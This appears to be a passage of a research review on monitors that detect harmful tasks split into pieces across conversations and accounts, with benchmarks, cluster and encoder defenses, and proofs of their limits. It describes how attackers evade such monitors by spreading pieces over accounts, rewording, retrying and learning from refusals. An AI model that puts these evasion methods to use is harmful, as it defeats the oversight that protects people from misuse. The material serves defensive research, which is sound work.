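Detection rates are hard to compare when tests use different thresholds. Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of attacks in the DeepContext test, where it flagged about 6% of harmless conversations. It caught 83% in the test by Pramod and colleagues, who let it flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. The two tests also used different attacks, so the threshold explains only part of the gap.

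For their October 2026 benchmark, the researchers turned the DecomposedHarm requests into full transcripts of an agent at work, with a language model writing the agent's messages and tool results. They then made a second version of each harmful transcript with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

They also marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal. A flag after the window can't prevent the harm, and one before it may interrupt work that still looks legitimate. The table shows results with Gemma 4, an open Google model, as the monitor. For the first two results columns, the researchers chose the best threshold for each measure after seeing the scores. For the last column, they set the threshold beforehand using separate harmless transcripts,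 so the false-positive rate varied between 8% and 13%.

| What the monitor judges | Attacks caught at any point (transcripts) | First flag inside the window | Inside the window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, overall intent | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Whole conversation, agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Suspicious quotes from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 38% |

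The benchmark confirms the main 2025 finding that a monitor does better with the conversation's history. For all nine models tested both ways, judging overall intent from the whole conversation gave an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than judging the latest message. This isn't fully independent evidence, because the harmful requests came from the same 2025 collection.

A longer history did not help every monitor, though. When Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either a whole conversation or its last five turns, none did better with the whole conversation and three did worse. Pramod and colleagues asked their monitor what the tasks could achieve together, which may be why the extra text helped it more.

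The results also supported the finding that monitors can work with little compute. A model with 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 when judging overall intent. Mixing in harmless requests, which had made attacks harder to recognize in the 2025 study, lowered detection by only one to five percentage points. However, this dilution was mild, with a harmless request in about half the gaps between harmful ones.

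The advice on how to prompt a small monitor held up less well. With Gemma 4, the prompts containing worked examples flagged more than 10% of harmless transcripts at every usable threshold. Step-by-step reasoning produced 49 to 80 times as much output and raised the AUC by at most 0.04. With Qwen3.6, another open model, it produced 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly lowered the AUC. Pramod and colleagues ran the prompts on agent transcripts and averaged several answers, so the advice may still hold in that setting.

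They also tested a different threat, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a web page or an email. The harmless transcripts contained the same instruction, but the agent ignored it. Gemma 4's AUC was 0.52 when it judged the conversation's overall intent and 0.99 when it judged the agent's latest action. A monitor designed for split requests can therefore do little better than chance against another kind of misuse.

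### Early flags and refused requests

Almost all the flags outside the window came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was unjustified. Many early flags therefore had a real basis, but whether to act on them depends on how often harmless users take the same preparatory steps.

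The researchers also made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses to take the first harmful step. When Gemma 4 judged overall intent, it flagged 95% of these versions and rated the refusal 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion, apparently because the refusal described the harm the agent declined to cause. When it judged the latest action, it flagged 47%. Stopping these conversations would achieve little, since the agent had already refused. But a record of the refusal could help a monitor that follows the account, because the user may try again elsewhere.

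In a small test of evasion, a language model rewrote the text of 40 attack transcripts that the monitor had caught, with up to five tries at each. Two of the rewritten transcripts got past the overall-intent monitor, and at most one got past the latest-action monitor. The model could not change the user's requests or the agent's actions, so a real attacker would have many more options.

The 10% limit on false flags is also generous. At 2%, five of the six combinations of monitor and threat that the researchers checked with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. A monitor that catches 94% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless conversations would raise 940 correct flags and 99,900 false ones. DeepContext, at its reported rates, would raise about 830 correct flags and 35,000 false ones.

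## Can a monitor find one attack spread over many accounts?

A monitor that keeps a separate history for each account cannot combine queries from different accounts. Suppose a service uses an inventory like Magnet's and flags any user who obtains three of an attack's five components. If an attacker gets each component through a different account, each inventory has only one entry and the monitor flags none of the accounts. The memory of 30 suspicious queries per user that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested in 2025 has the same weakness, because it depends on the service being able to trace all of an attacker's queries to one person.

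A decomposition attack also takes fewer new accounts than a search for a working jailbreak. In the earlier example, an attacker making 300 tries at ten per account needed 30 accounts. An attacker who splits a task into ten pieces needs at most ten accounts, one per piece, which would cost about $3 in the United States and $49 in Japan at the prices given earlier.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested per-account monitoring by mixing simulated attempts to copy a model into real chat logs. Fifty accounts split about 1,640 queries a week, so each sent about as many as an ordinary user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught these attempts in at most 1% of weeks.

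Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack to test defenses against it. A weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, acts as supervisor. It divides a cybersecurity exercise into narrow jobs and gives each one to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, which never sees the overall goal. The supervisor solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with help from the GPT-5.2 copies. A standard monitor, which reads only the current conversation, caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation. At similar false-positive rates, it caught only a fifth of the distributed attacks.

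An attacker whose supervisor is a stronger open model gains little from the monitored service. One such model, GLM-5, solved 90% of the exercises without any workers.

### The cost of searching everyone's requests

A service could instead search all its users' requests together, but a language model can't reread the whole history each time a message arrives. The service can reduce the computation needed by turning each request into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

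Even then, the comparisons take a lot of computation. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, comparing a new request with a million earlier ones takes a billion multiplications. Regrouping the whole collection would take hundreds of thousands of times as many, because every request has to be compared with every other, and the groups would be out of date when the next request arrived.

Brown and colleagues avoid both calculations by keeping a running set of clusters of similar conversations and comparing each new request only with the center of each cluster. If a million past requests form 5,000 clusters, checking a new request takes 5 million multiplications instead of a billion.

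### Building clusters as requests arrive

The monitor published in May 2026 handles each request in five steps:

1. **Score.** A language model reads the current conversation and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1. The service can refuse a blatantly harmful request at this point.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers.
3. **Route.** The monitor finds the cluster whose center is most similar to the new embedding. The conversation joins that cluster if the similarity reaches a threshold, and otherwise starts a new one.
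4. **Store.** Each cluster keeps a list of suspicious conversations, without duplicates and with the highest scores first.
5. **Judge.** If enough evidence has built up, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow the current request.

The routing rule can be written as

join cluster *j* if *e*·*c*ⱼ ≥ τ, otherwise open a new cluster

where *e* is the new embedding, *c*ⱼ is the center of the nearest cluster, *e*·*c*ⱼ is their similarity and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 0.7. A request with a similarity of 0.82 to one cluster and 0.55 to another joins the first. If its best similarity is 0.64, it starts a new cluster. The center moves slightly each time a conversation joins, and the monitor merges clusters that keep attracting the same conversations.

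The monitor calls the judge when the current request looks suspicious but not enough for an outright refusal, or when the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious conversations. For the second case, it adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the total passes a second threshold. It also requires *k* earlier conversations above a minimum score, so one high score isn't enough.

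Suppose the judge reads a cluster only when its five highest scores (*k* = 5) total more than 2. Five accounts send related requests that score 0.55, 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. No single score would justify a refusal, but they total 2.4, so the judge reads the requests. In a cluster of 500 harmless requests that each score 0.05, the top five total 0.25. Query Provenance Analysis, the image defense that sums similarities over a whole group, would rate a large group as more suspicious just because of its size. Counting only the top scores reduces that problem.

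The judge's instructions are to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because a conversation mentions software vulnerabilities. They also include the caveat that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

Each request therefore requires one reading by the standard monitor, one comparison per cluster and a sort of the results. The judge also reads only a small share of requests. For about 99% of traffic, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor alone. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

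### Attacks hidden in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic. They took harmless conversations from public records of coding agents and web tasks, and inserted distributed attacks at random points. The attacks came from the gpt-oss-120b supervisor and its GPT-5.2 workers. The standard monitor and the one with a shared history both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, so the comparison shows what the history adds.

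A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Shared history | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Shared history | 65.8% | 1.47% |
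| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Shared history | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. At those rates, in one test with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, refusals would interrupt about 1,170 harmless conversations instead of 2,450 for the same share of campaigns caught, though 1,170 is still a lot.

The researchers also measured how many harmful turns an attacker completed before a refusal, counting a missed campaign at its full length. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the shared history reduced this measure from 37.2 turns to 25.4. Part of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns, since the new monitor caught 85.0% of them and the standard monitor caught 68.3%.

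The experiment used 50 attack tasks, replayed with five samples of harmless traffic. The replays don't add new attacks, so an advantage of 11 percentage points is only about five or six tasks. The harmless traffic was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt security professionals, whose legitimate work looks most like an attack.

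### Two months of attempts to beat the monitor

Brown and colleagues then had six testers attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers could see each request's suspicion score and cluster, and could clear the monitor's memory at any time. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. Their targets were cybersecurity exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally could not, so getting past the monitor gave them help they needed.

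The testers tried four kinds of attack. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) that planted misleading text meant to sway the judge, and all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation. The second result is limited evidence of an improvement, because the standard monitor already caught nearly all attacks of this kind, and 29 out of 29 is consistent with a true rate of about 90%. For the other two kinds, distributed attacks and jailbreaks presented as ordinary programming work, the researchers report how the chance of a flag changed as related activity built up.

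The chance of a flag rose with the amount of related text in other sessions. The length of the current conversation mattered less, with flags becoming more common over the first few thousand tokens and then leveling off. The finding about jailbreaks surprised the researchers, who had designed the monitor for distributed attacks, but it fits how people search for a jailbreak. Testers who were refused tended to try a variant of the same prompt, even under a new user ID. The variants had similar meanings, so the monitor could show the judge several at once. A per-account history would have lost this evidence after an account ban, but the clusters kept it.

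The link between related activity and flags may be partly circular, because a tester who keeps failing makes more attempts. The attacks that are hardest to disguise could therefore also leave the longest histories.

The exercise exposed two faults. First, superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack over neighboring clusters, which delayed the judge's review. The revised monitor therefore checks a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous cases stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms about ordinary users. The monitor now removes duplicates, ranks the rest by how suspicious they are and shows the judge only the top cases.

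The test was demanding because the testers had an inside view of the monitor, but other conditions may have favored the monitor. Testers could work in isolated copies of its memory, where there was probably little harmless traffic to hide among. The 82% may also combine results from several versions, so it may not reflect the final design alone.

Outside researchers have since rebuilt the cluster monitor. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 77% to 0% for one unmodified repeated-query attack and from 80% to 9% for another, but that attackers who adapted got through again. The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for a stateless classifier.

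### Matching requests by purpose

Clustering queries by general meaning works best when the pieces of an attack resemble one another, but often they don't. Someone preparing a fraud might ask one question about invoice formats and another about how companies approve payments, and an ordinary embedding model may place the two far apart.

In April 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues released *TwinGate*, a system with an encoder trained to bring such pieces together. It treats the service's traffic as a single anonymous stream and relies entirely on the text, without account names, network addresses or session records.

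TwinGate has two encoders. The first is an existing model, used unchanged, that measures whether two requests mean nearly the same thing. The second is another existing language model, trained further to measure whether two requests serve the same harmful goal.

Training the second encoder required many examples of split tasks. The researchers collected about 8,700 harmful goals and 250,000 harmless ones, and had three language models divide them into separate requests. They used the same three models for both groups so that the encoder couldn't recognize an attack by its writing style. They kept a harmful example only if its pieces passed individually and the combined answers were harmful. Another 604,000 standalone harmless requests brought the total to 3.62 million. The training and test data contained different goals.

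The training uses the same kind of loss as AdvQDet. For each request that serves a harmful goal, the loss is small when the request is much closer to others with the same goal than to the rest of the training batch, including harmless requests.

Suppose *t* in that formula is 0.1. A request has a similarity of 0.8 to its only partner and 0.7 to a harmless request, which is the only other request in the batch. The loss is then 0.31. If training lowers the harmless request's similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.002.

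The researchers calculate this loss only for harmful requests, so training pushes harmless requests away from harmful groups but doesn't pull them toward each other. This matters because TwinGate treats closeness as a sign of an attack. When they trained a version that also pulled together the pieces of harmless tasks, its accuracy collapsed.

The training data also included each complete harmful goal as a common reference point for its pieces. If two pieces are each within a distance of 0.3 of the goal, they are at most 0.6 apart, even if their wording has little in common. The test traffic did not include the complete goals, since a real attacker would avoid stating one.

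### How TwinGate decides

When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses the unchanged encoder to find the earlier request with the closest meaning. If the two are nearly equivalent, it copies the earlier decision and stops. This protects popular harmless questions, which would otherwise look like a cluster of related requests. But if the system wrongly blocks a common question once, later users who ask it will get the same refusal.

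If no earlier request is nearly equivalent, TwinGate uses the trained encoder to find the one with the closest purpose. It blocks the new request if the similarity between the two passes a threshold, and otherwise lets it through. It then stores both encodings and the decision. No language model checks whether the match makes sense, which keeps the process fast but makes the decision depend entirely on the encoder and the threshold.

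An attack's first request normally gets through, because the history doesn't yet contain anything related. The researchers tested whether to wait for more than one match:

| Earlier matches required | Harmful goals caught | Average position of first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With one match, an attacker gets 1.65 answers on average before the first block. A goal counts as caught if TwinGate blocks any of its requests, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker could still get the remaining pieces by trying again.

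TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful goals in the main test while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that reread a fixed window of recent traffic had fairly competitive recall but flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. The comparison disadvantages the window monitor, because other researchers designed it for a single conversation and this test applied it to a mixture of requests from unrelated users.

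At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a service that handles 1,000 harmless requests a second would wrongly block up to two a second, or about 170,000 a day. The researchers had also removed duplicates from the test data, so the result doesn't show how well the copying step handles the repetition in real traffic.

### Fast searches and a short memory

TwinGate compares each new request with every stored one, which Brown and colleagues thought would take too much computation. It can do this because it keeps the encodings in the memory of graphics processors, which perform many multiplications at once. On four of these processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of requests took less than 300 milliseconds. The comparison systems handled about 200 requests a second. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while TwinGate's encoders have about 400 million.

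The size of the store is the tighter limit. One processor held as many as six million requests without slowing down, but at seven million the slowest 1% of requests took more than 840 milliseconds. At 1,000 requests a second, a store of six million fills in 100 minutes. If it simply deletes the oldest requests first, an attacker who spaced requests two hours apart could avoid ever having two in the store at once.

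Sun, Li and colleagues reduce this problem by merging similar old requests into one entry and keeping an entry longer each time a request matches it. In a test where each attack's pieces were as far apart as possible, accuracy held up well when the monitor had room for only a quarter of all requests, and began to drop noticeably at 15%. Even with storage limited to a quarter, a service with 1,000 requests a second would need to store about 650 million entries to cover 30 days, the retention period that OpenAI and Anthropic use. That would take 108 processors for each of the two sets of encodings.

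The researchers also tested attackers who knew how TwinGate works. An automated decomposition attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defense and 9% with TwinGate. Rewording every request raised the success rate with TwinGate to 16%, and an attacker who used the trained encoder's exact weights to choose less recognizable wording reached 18%. Making more attempts barely helped. As in the tests of the cluster monitor, failed attempts added to the history and made later ones easier to recognize.

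Attempts to make TwinGate block ordinary users also failed. A simulated attacker planted altered versions of harmless requests just before other users sent the originals, but the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2% of requests.

The designers ran these tests themselves, and the results did not carry over to a harder setting. In August, Sun and colleagues, a team with the same lead researcher, found that adapted versions of TwinGate and the cluster monitor blocked no attacks within the team's false-positive limits.

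### Why attacks get harder to find as traffic grows

Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. Their results show more clearly that detection falls than that the advantage narrows. The shared history gained roughly 6 to 12 percentage points over the standard monitor with ten harmless conversations per attack conversation, and 11 points with 100, though at different false-positive rates.

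There is good reason to expect the gap to narrow, because larger clusters of harmless conversations collect more mistaken scores. Suppose the standard monitor mistakenly gives 1% of harmless conversations on some topic a moderately suspicious score, and the judge reviews a cluster once it contains five such scores. If the mistakes are independent, a cluster of 100 harmless conversations has a 0.3% chance of reaching five, while a cluster of 1,000 has a 97% chance. The attack still contributes the same few suspicious conversations, but harmless clusters now look just as suspicious. The service can raise its threshold and miss more attacks, or run more reviews and accept the judge's mistakes.

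The judge can also miss pieces of an attack if it reads only the highest-scoring cases in a cluster and many harmless conversations score slightly higher than those pieces.

Like the image detectors, TwinGate produces more false matches as its store grows. Its test data contained about 360,000 requests. Suppose a harmless request has a 0.2% chance of a false match in a history of that size, and each stored request adds an independent chance. With six million stored requests, the false-positive rate would be about 3%. Merging old entries would reduce this rate. A stricter threshold would too, but it would miss more attacks. TwinGate's tests with millions of stored requests measured speed but not accuracy.

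Khilar provides the clearest evidence from real chat logs, although its attackers were trying to copy a model rather than carry out a harmful task in pieces. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose topics had shifted in the same direction. In 17 weeks of data set aside for a final test, its detectors caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. But the attackers controlled at least 14% of the accounts in each test, far more than a large service would expect.

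When Khilar mixed the attackers into larger populations, one detector's success rate fell from 100% to zero as the attackers' share of accounts dropped from 20% to 0.5%. This was partly because the detector's search picked out other accounts. The attackers' accounts would still have scored above the alarm threshold if the detector had examined them as a group.

Ordinary users also form groups that look coordinated. Students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. To be detected, an attack has to stand out more than the most unusual of these groups, and a larger service has more such groups. In Khilar's earlier tests, harmless groups that ran a standard set of math questions from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as attempts to copy the model did.

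A service could make an attack easier to find by filtering its traffic before searching for groups. If only 1% of requests concern cybersecurity and nearly all attack pieces do, keeping only those requests would raise the attack's share of traffic from one request in 10,000 to about one in 100. But the pieces of the distributed attack that Brown and colleagues built are worded as ordinary engineering work, so a filter strict enough to remove most harmless traffic could also remove much of the attack.

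## What can a query history not reveal when accounts cannot be linked?

The monitors in the last section missed attacks partly because their language models and encoders made mistakes, and better models would make fewer. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues asked what an ideal monitor still could not detect if it had unlimited computing power and a complete record of every request to the service.

The monitor is assumed to know exactly what each answer would let a person do and which requests belong to the same linked group. Its record lacks only who ends up with the answers, because an attacker can combine them on their own computer.

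### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a harmful program needs three functions, and three new accounts each ask for a different one. The accounts might belong to three programmers who have never met and each need one function for their own work, or to a single attacker who combines the answers. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, the query history cannot reveal which is true.

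Any rule that relies only on this record must treat the two worlds alike, even though the third request comes from an attacker in one and a programmer in the other. Refusing the request would wrongly turn away the programmer, and allowing it would complete the attacker's program. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the odds of refusal would be the same in both worlds.

Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for anything the service calculates from the requests, including embeddings, suspicion scores and the answer the model is about to give. Reading the answer lets a monitor judge more accurately what one person will receive, but the answer contains no information about which other answers that person already has.

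In a related argument about single requests, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) held that training a model to resist manipulative prompts cannot ensure safety, because some questions have both harmless and harmful uses.

Real attacks will often differ a little from harmless traffic. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows how the size of that difference limits monitors that read one transcript. If the best possible test flags harmful transcripts only 20 percentage points more often than harmless ones, no monitor can average more than 60% accuracy across the two groups.

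### What protection costs when the attacker gets one try

A service that can't tell the worlds apart can still stop attacks by refusing requests in both. The cost falls on the harmless users who wanted the same thing. For an attacker who sends each piece once, from accounts that give nothing away, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable attack success rate is

success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

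*B* is the average number of matched harmless requests that the service refuses during one attack campaign. *D* is the number of matched harmless requests for a task's rarest piece, summed over the tasks if there are several.

Suppose one of the pieces has five matched harmless requests and the others have more. The service then receives six requests for the rarest piece, and any of them could be the attacker's. A rule that has a 20% chance of stopping the attacker's request also has a 20% chance of refusing each of the other five, so on average it wrongly refuses one request, while the attacker still succeeds 80% of the time.

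The service can reach this limit by refusing all six requests in one out of five campaigns, chosen at random, and none in the rest. To stop every attack, it would have to refuse all six requests in every campaign.

The service can stop the attack with the fewest wrongful refusals by blocking its rarest piece. If nobody else ever asked for that piece, the service could block it without refusing any matched harmless request. For a piece with 50 matched harmless requests, accepting one wrongful refusal on average would give the service only a 2% chance of stopping the attack.

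The formula assumes that each piece belongs to only one task. When tasks share pieces, one refusal can disrupt several tasks. In Sun and colleagues' data, sharing 80% of the pieces lowered the cost of stopping every attack by about a quarter.

### When harmless users are familiar

Accounts can still sometimes help the service distinguish an attacker from ordinary users. Suppose ordinary requests for a function nearly always come from a few software companies with long-standing accounts, while the attacker uses a new account for each piece. The service can then allow requests from accounts it recognizes and refuse the first request from any new one.

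Sun and colleagues calculated the effect on 11,393 matched harmless requests covering 91 harmful tasks. When the harmless requests for each piece came from one stable, recognizable group, this rule stopped every one-try attack while refusing 0.8% of the harmless requests. When every harmless request came from a new account, the rule had to refuse 17.5% of them to stop every attack.

Across random groupings between these extremes, with the service allowed to refuse 1% of matched harmless requests, the median attack success rate was 80%. The rate was 36% or lower in the twentieth of groupings most favorable to the defense and 91% or higher in the least favorable twentieth. The same query history can therefore help the defense a lot or very little, depending on how ordinary users' requests are grouped.

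### What retries change

If attackers and harmless users can both retry after a refusal, the limit becomes

success = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d* × (*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*)))

where *R* is the number of tries at each piece and *β* is the share of matched harmless requests that the service refuses. The remaining quantity, *d*, is the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack if nobody retried. The table shows the result when the service refuses 1%.

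| Tries per piece | Attack success, median grouping (*d* = 0.0506) | Attack success, familiar accounts (*d* = 0.0080) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 37% |
| 16 | 99% | 92% |

To stop an attacker who tries 16 times, the service has to refuse all 16 requests. Harmless users retry too, so shutting one out also takes 16 refusals. If the service can refuse only 1% of requests, it can shut out only about a sixteenth as many people as it could if each person made only one request. Protection shrinks in proportion, even in the favorable case.

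The result depends on how the service counts its mistakes. Sun and colleagues give a second formula that counts each shut-out harmless user once, however often they try:

success = max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*)

Here *f* is the share of matched harmless users whom the service refuses on every try, and the number of tries no longer appears. If the service accepts shutting out 1% of these users, attack success in the median grouping stays at 80% whether everyone tries once or 16 times. In the table's middle column, by contrast, the share of users shut out falls from 1% to 0.06% as the tries increase. The second count is arguably closer to the real harm, since someone refused 16 times has lost only one answer. By that measure, retries do not weaken a perfectly consistent monitor.

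Real monitors are inconsistent, and an attacker can look for a version of a request that gets through. An attacker who splits a task into pieces needs every piece to get through, which helps the defender at first. Suppose a task has four pieces and the attacker's best approach gets each one through 60% of the time. The attacker completes the task 13% of the time with one try per piece, and 96% of the time with five independent tries per piece.

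### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

Sun and colleagues then tested working defenses. They started with 491 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity and kept the 262 that the attacker's own model failed and the protected service refused when asked to do the whole task. For each of these, the service answered every piece when asked separately, and the combined answers formed a program that passed its tests. The attacker's model was a version of Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed. In 91 of the 262 tasks, every piece had at least ten matched harmless requests.

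Language models wrote the matched harmless requests by putting each of the attacker's pieces into an ordinary setting. The researchers kept a request only if the service's answer passed the same software tests as the attacker's piece. They added 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from public records of chatbot conversations.

The ten policies were no defense, two stateless classifiers, six monitors that use history and one monitor that recognizes the pieces perfectly. A policy was acceptable only if it refused at most 1% of matched harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows the results for an attacker with one try per piece. Attack success is the share of tasks completed, averaged over families of similar tasks. The last two rows vary what information the perfect monitor has.

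| Policy | Attack success (tasks) | Matched harmless requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cluster monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Judge with a list of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
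| Judge with a record of pieces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching against known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition, whole service | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition, one linked group at a time | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect recognition plus knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the judge with a running summary lowered attack success while staying within both limits, and it stopped about one attack in 40. On 11 further families of tasks held out from training and calibration, when matched harmless requests were plentiful, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time against every acceptable policy, and always succeeded with a second try.

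In the last three rows, the perfect monitor's results depend on whose requests go into one history. When the whole service's requests are pooled, it stops every attack but refuses more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. With hindsight, refusing about 17% would have been enough, but the monitor has to decide on each request before it sees later ones. With a separate record for each linked group, it refuses no harmless requests and stops no attacks. It avoids both missed attacks and harmless refusals only when it knows who combines the answers.

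Recognizing requests for protected pieces was a smaller obstacle. Five of the eight scoring methods distinguished them from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. But at a typical threshold on the new families, the monitors refused the attacker's requests only about 3% more often, in relative terms, than matched harmless requests.

The experiment's design largely guarantees this last result. For each piece, the researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's, without changing its text or account label. This stops a monitor from succeeding just because the attack requests came from a different source, but it also builds the two-worlds assumption into the test. The experiment can measure how far working monitors fall short of the ideal one, but not whether real attackers' requests look like everyone else's.

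### Learning from refusals alone

An attacker can find an approach that gets past a monitor without knowing how the monitor works. Sun and colleagues gave a simulated attacker a fixed set of approaches that differed in how requests were presented and how they were spread over accounts. After each request, the attacker learned only whether the service had allowed it. The attacker chose its approaches by Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option about as often as the results so far suggest it is the best.

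Across 3,072 combinations of conditions, an attacker who learned from earlier exchanges had a median success rate of 99.4% with one try per piece. An attacker who kept to one approach reached 47.2%, and one who knew every approach's true odds from the start reached 99.8%. The service learns much less from the same exchanges, because it can't tell from a refusal whether the person it refused was an attacker.

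In another part of the experiment, the attack requests differed from harmless ones in a way that two simple monitors could learn. On the first try, attackers succeeded 9% of the time against one monitor and never against the other. After one retry, which could use different wording and a new account, they succeeded 99% of the time against both.

The learner's result probably overstates the danger to a service with a good query history. The service began each practice request in the same clean state, so it had none of the evidence from earlier failures that helped the cluster monitor and TwinGate catch later attempts.

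Practice may also cost the attacker money. Before the tests on new families, the attacker collected 2,048 allow-or-block answers. If each answer needed its own account, the accounts would cost about $530 in the United States or $10,100 in Japan at the prices given earlier, far more than the handful of accounts needed for the attack itself.

### How much the retests say about the original systems

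TwinGate and the cluster monitor caught most attacks in their developers' tests but stop none in the table. Most of that difference may come from how Sun and colleagues adapted the two defenses.

The adapted TwinGate processed only the first 64 tokens of each request. The requests were typically well over 1,000 tokens long, so this was less than 5% of the text. In the matched harmless requests, more than half of the processed text was a standard opening. TwinGate's approximate search also often missed the most similar earlier request.

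The researchers fixed all of these problems in a follow-up. TwinGate then distinguished requests for protected pieces from unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.78, but it still did no better than chance at distinguishing an attack request from a matched harmless one. It also gave nearly every request for a protected piece a similarity of at least 0.999 to some earlier request, so no threshold within the limits stopped any attacks.

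TwinGate's encoder was trained on Sun, Li and colleagues' collection of split-up questions about many kinds of harm, while these tests used long programming requests. The failure may therefore have as much to do with unfamiliar material as with unlinkable accounts.

The retest of the cluster monitor replaced its original judge, GPT-4.1 mini, with a 2-billion-parameter model that was shown only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched harmless requests began with a background passage longer than that, so the judge never saw the actual question. After calibration, the monitor's threshold was set so that it refused nothing. When the researchers removed the passage, the judge gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests. This is weak evidence against clustering, because such a judge would fail with any method of collecting evidence.

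Sun and colleagues themselves report the flaw behind part of this. All the matched harmless requests opened with the same 162 characters, which never appeared in the original attack requests. A classifier based on word patterns could therefore tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, for reasons unrelated to harm. After the researchers deleted the passage, every scoring method fell to about chance. Rotating the attacker's role had already kept the flaw from making the defenses look better than they were, but it did not let the judges assess the requests properly.

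### Why the results of May 2026 were better

The proofs are stronger evidence than the retests, but they don't contradict the earlier successes. In the traffic that Brown and colleagues simulated, few harmless requests were for the same things as the attack requests, so a cluster of attack pieces stood out.

Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this when matched harmless requests are scarce. With only one such request for each attack request on the new families, the judge with a running summary held attack success to 40% on the first try. With more than 11, no acceptable policy held it below 99%. Scarcity therefore helped, but five tries still raised the 40% success rate to 84%.

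TurnGate, the dialogue monitor that also appeared in May, uses information that a defender loses when accounts cannot be linked. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reads the whole conversation and the model's proposed answer, and tries to block the first answer that would complete what the user needs to cause harm. The same questions might be dangerous only if the model supplies the missing detail instead of replying in general terms.

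The researchers trained it on 8,000 harmful dialogues and 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical terms. This works because one person receives all the answers in a dialogue.

How much this limit matters in practice depends first on whether attackers' accounts really are unlinkable. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs (2026)* describes using language models to match people's accounts by what they write, including separate portions of one person's Reddit history. Such a method might link accounts that share no payment card or network address. The attacker's requests would contain fewer identifying clues if a language model wrote them, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The method would also link innocent people's accounts.

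The number of ordinary users who want the same pieces matters just as much. Sun and colleagues constructed their matched harmless requests, and no one can tell from public data how common such requests are or how often people combine answers outside the service. The number may also vary by subject. Many programmers might need a function that reads a file, while hardly anyone outside a specialist field might need a particular step in a laboratory procedure.

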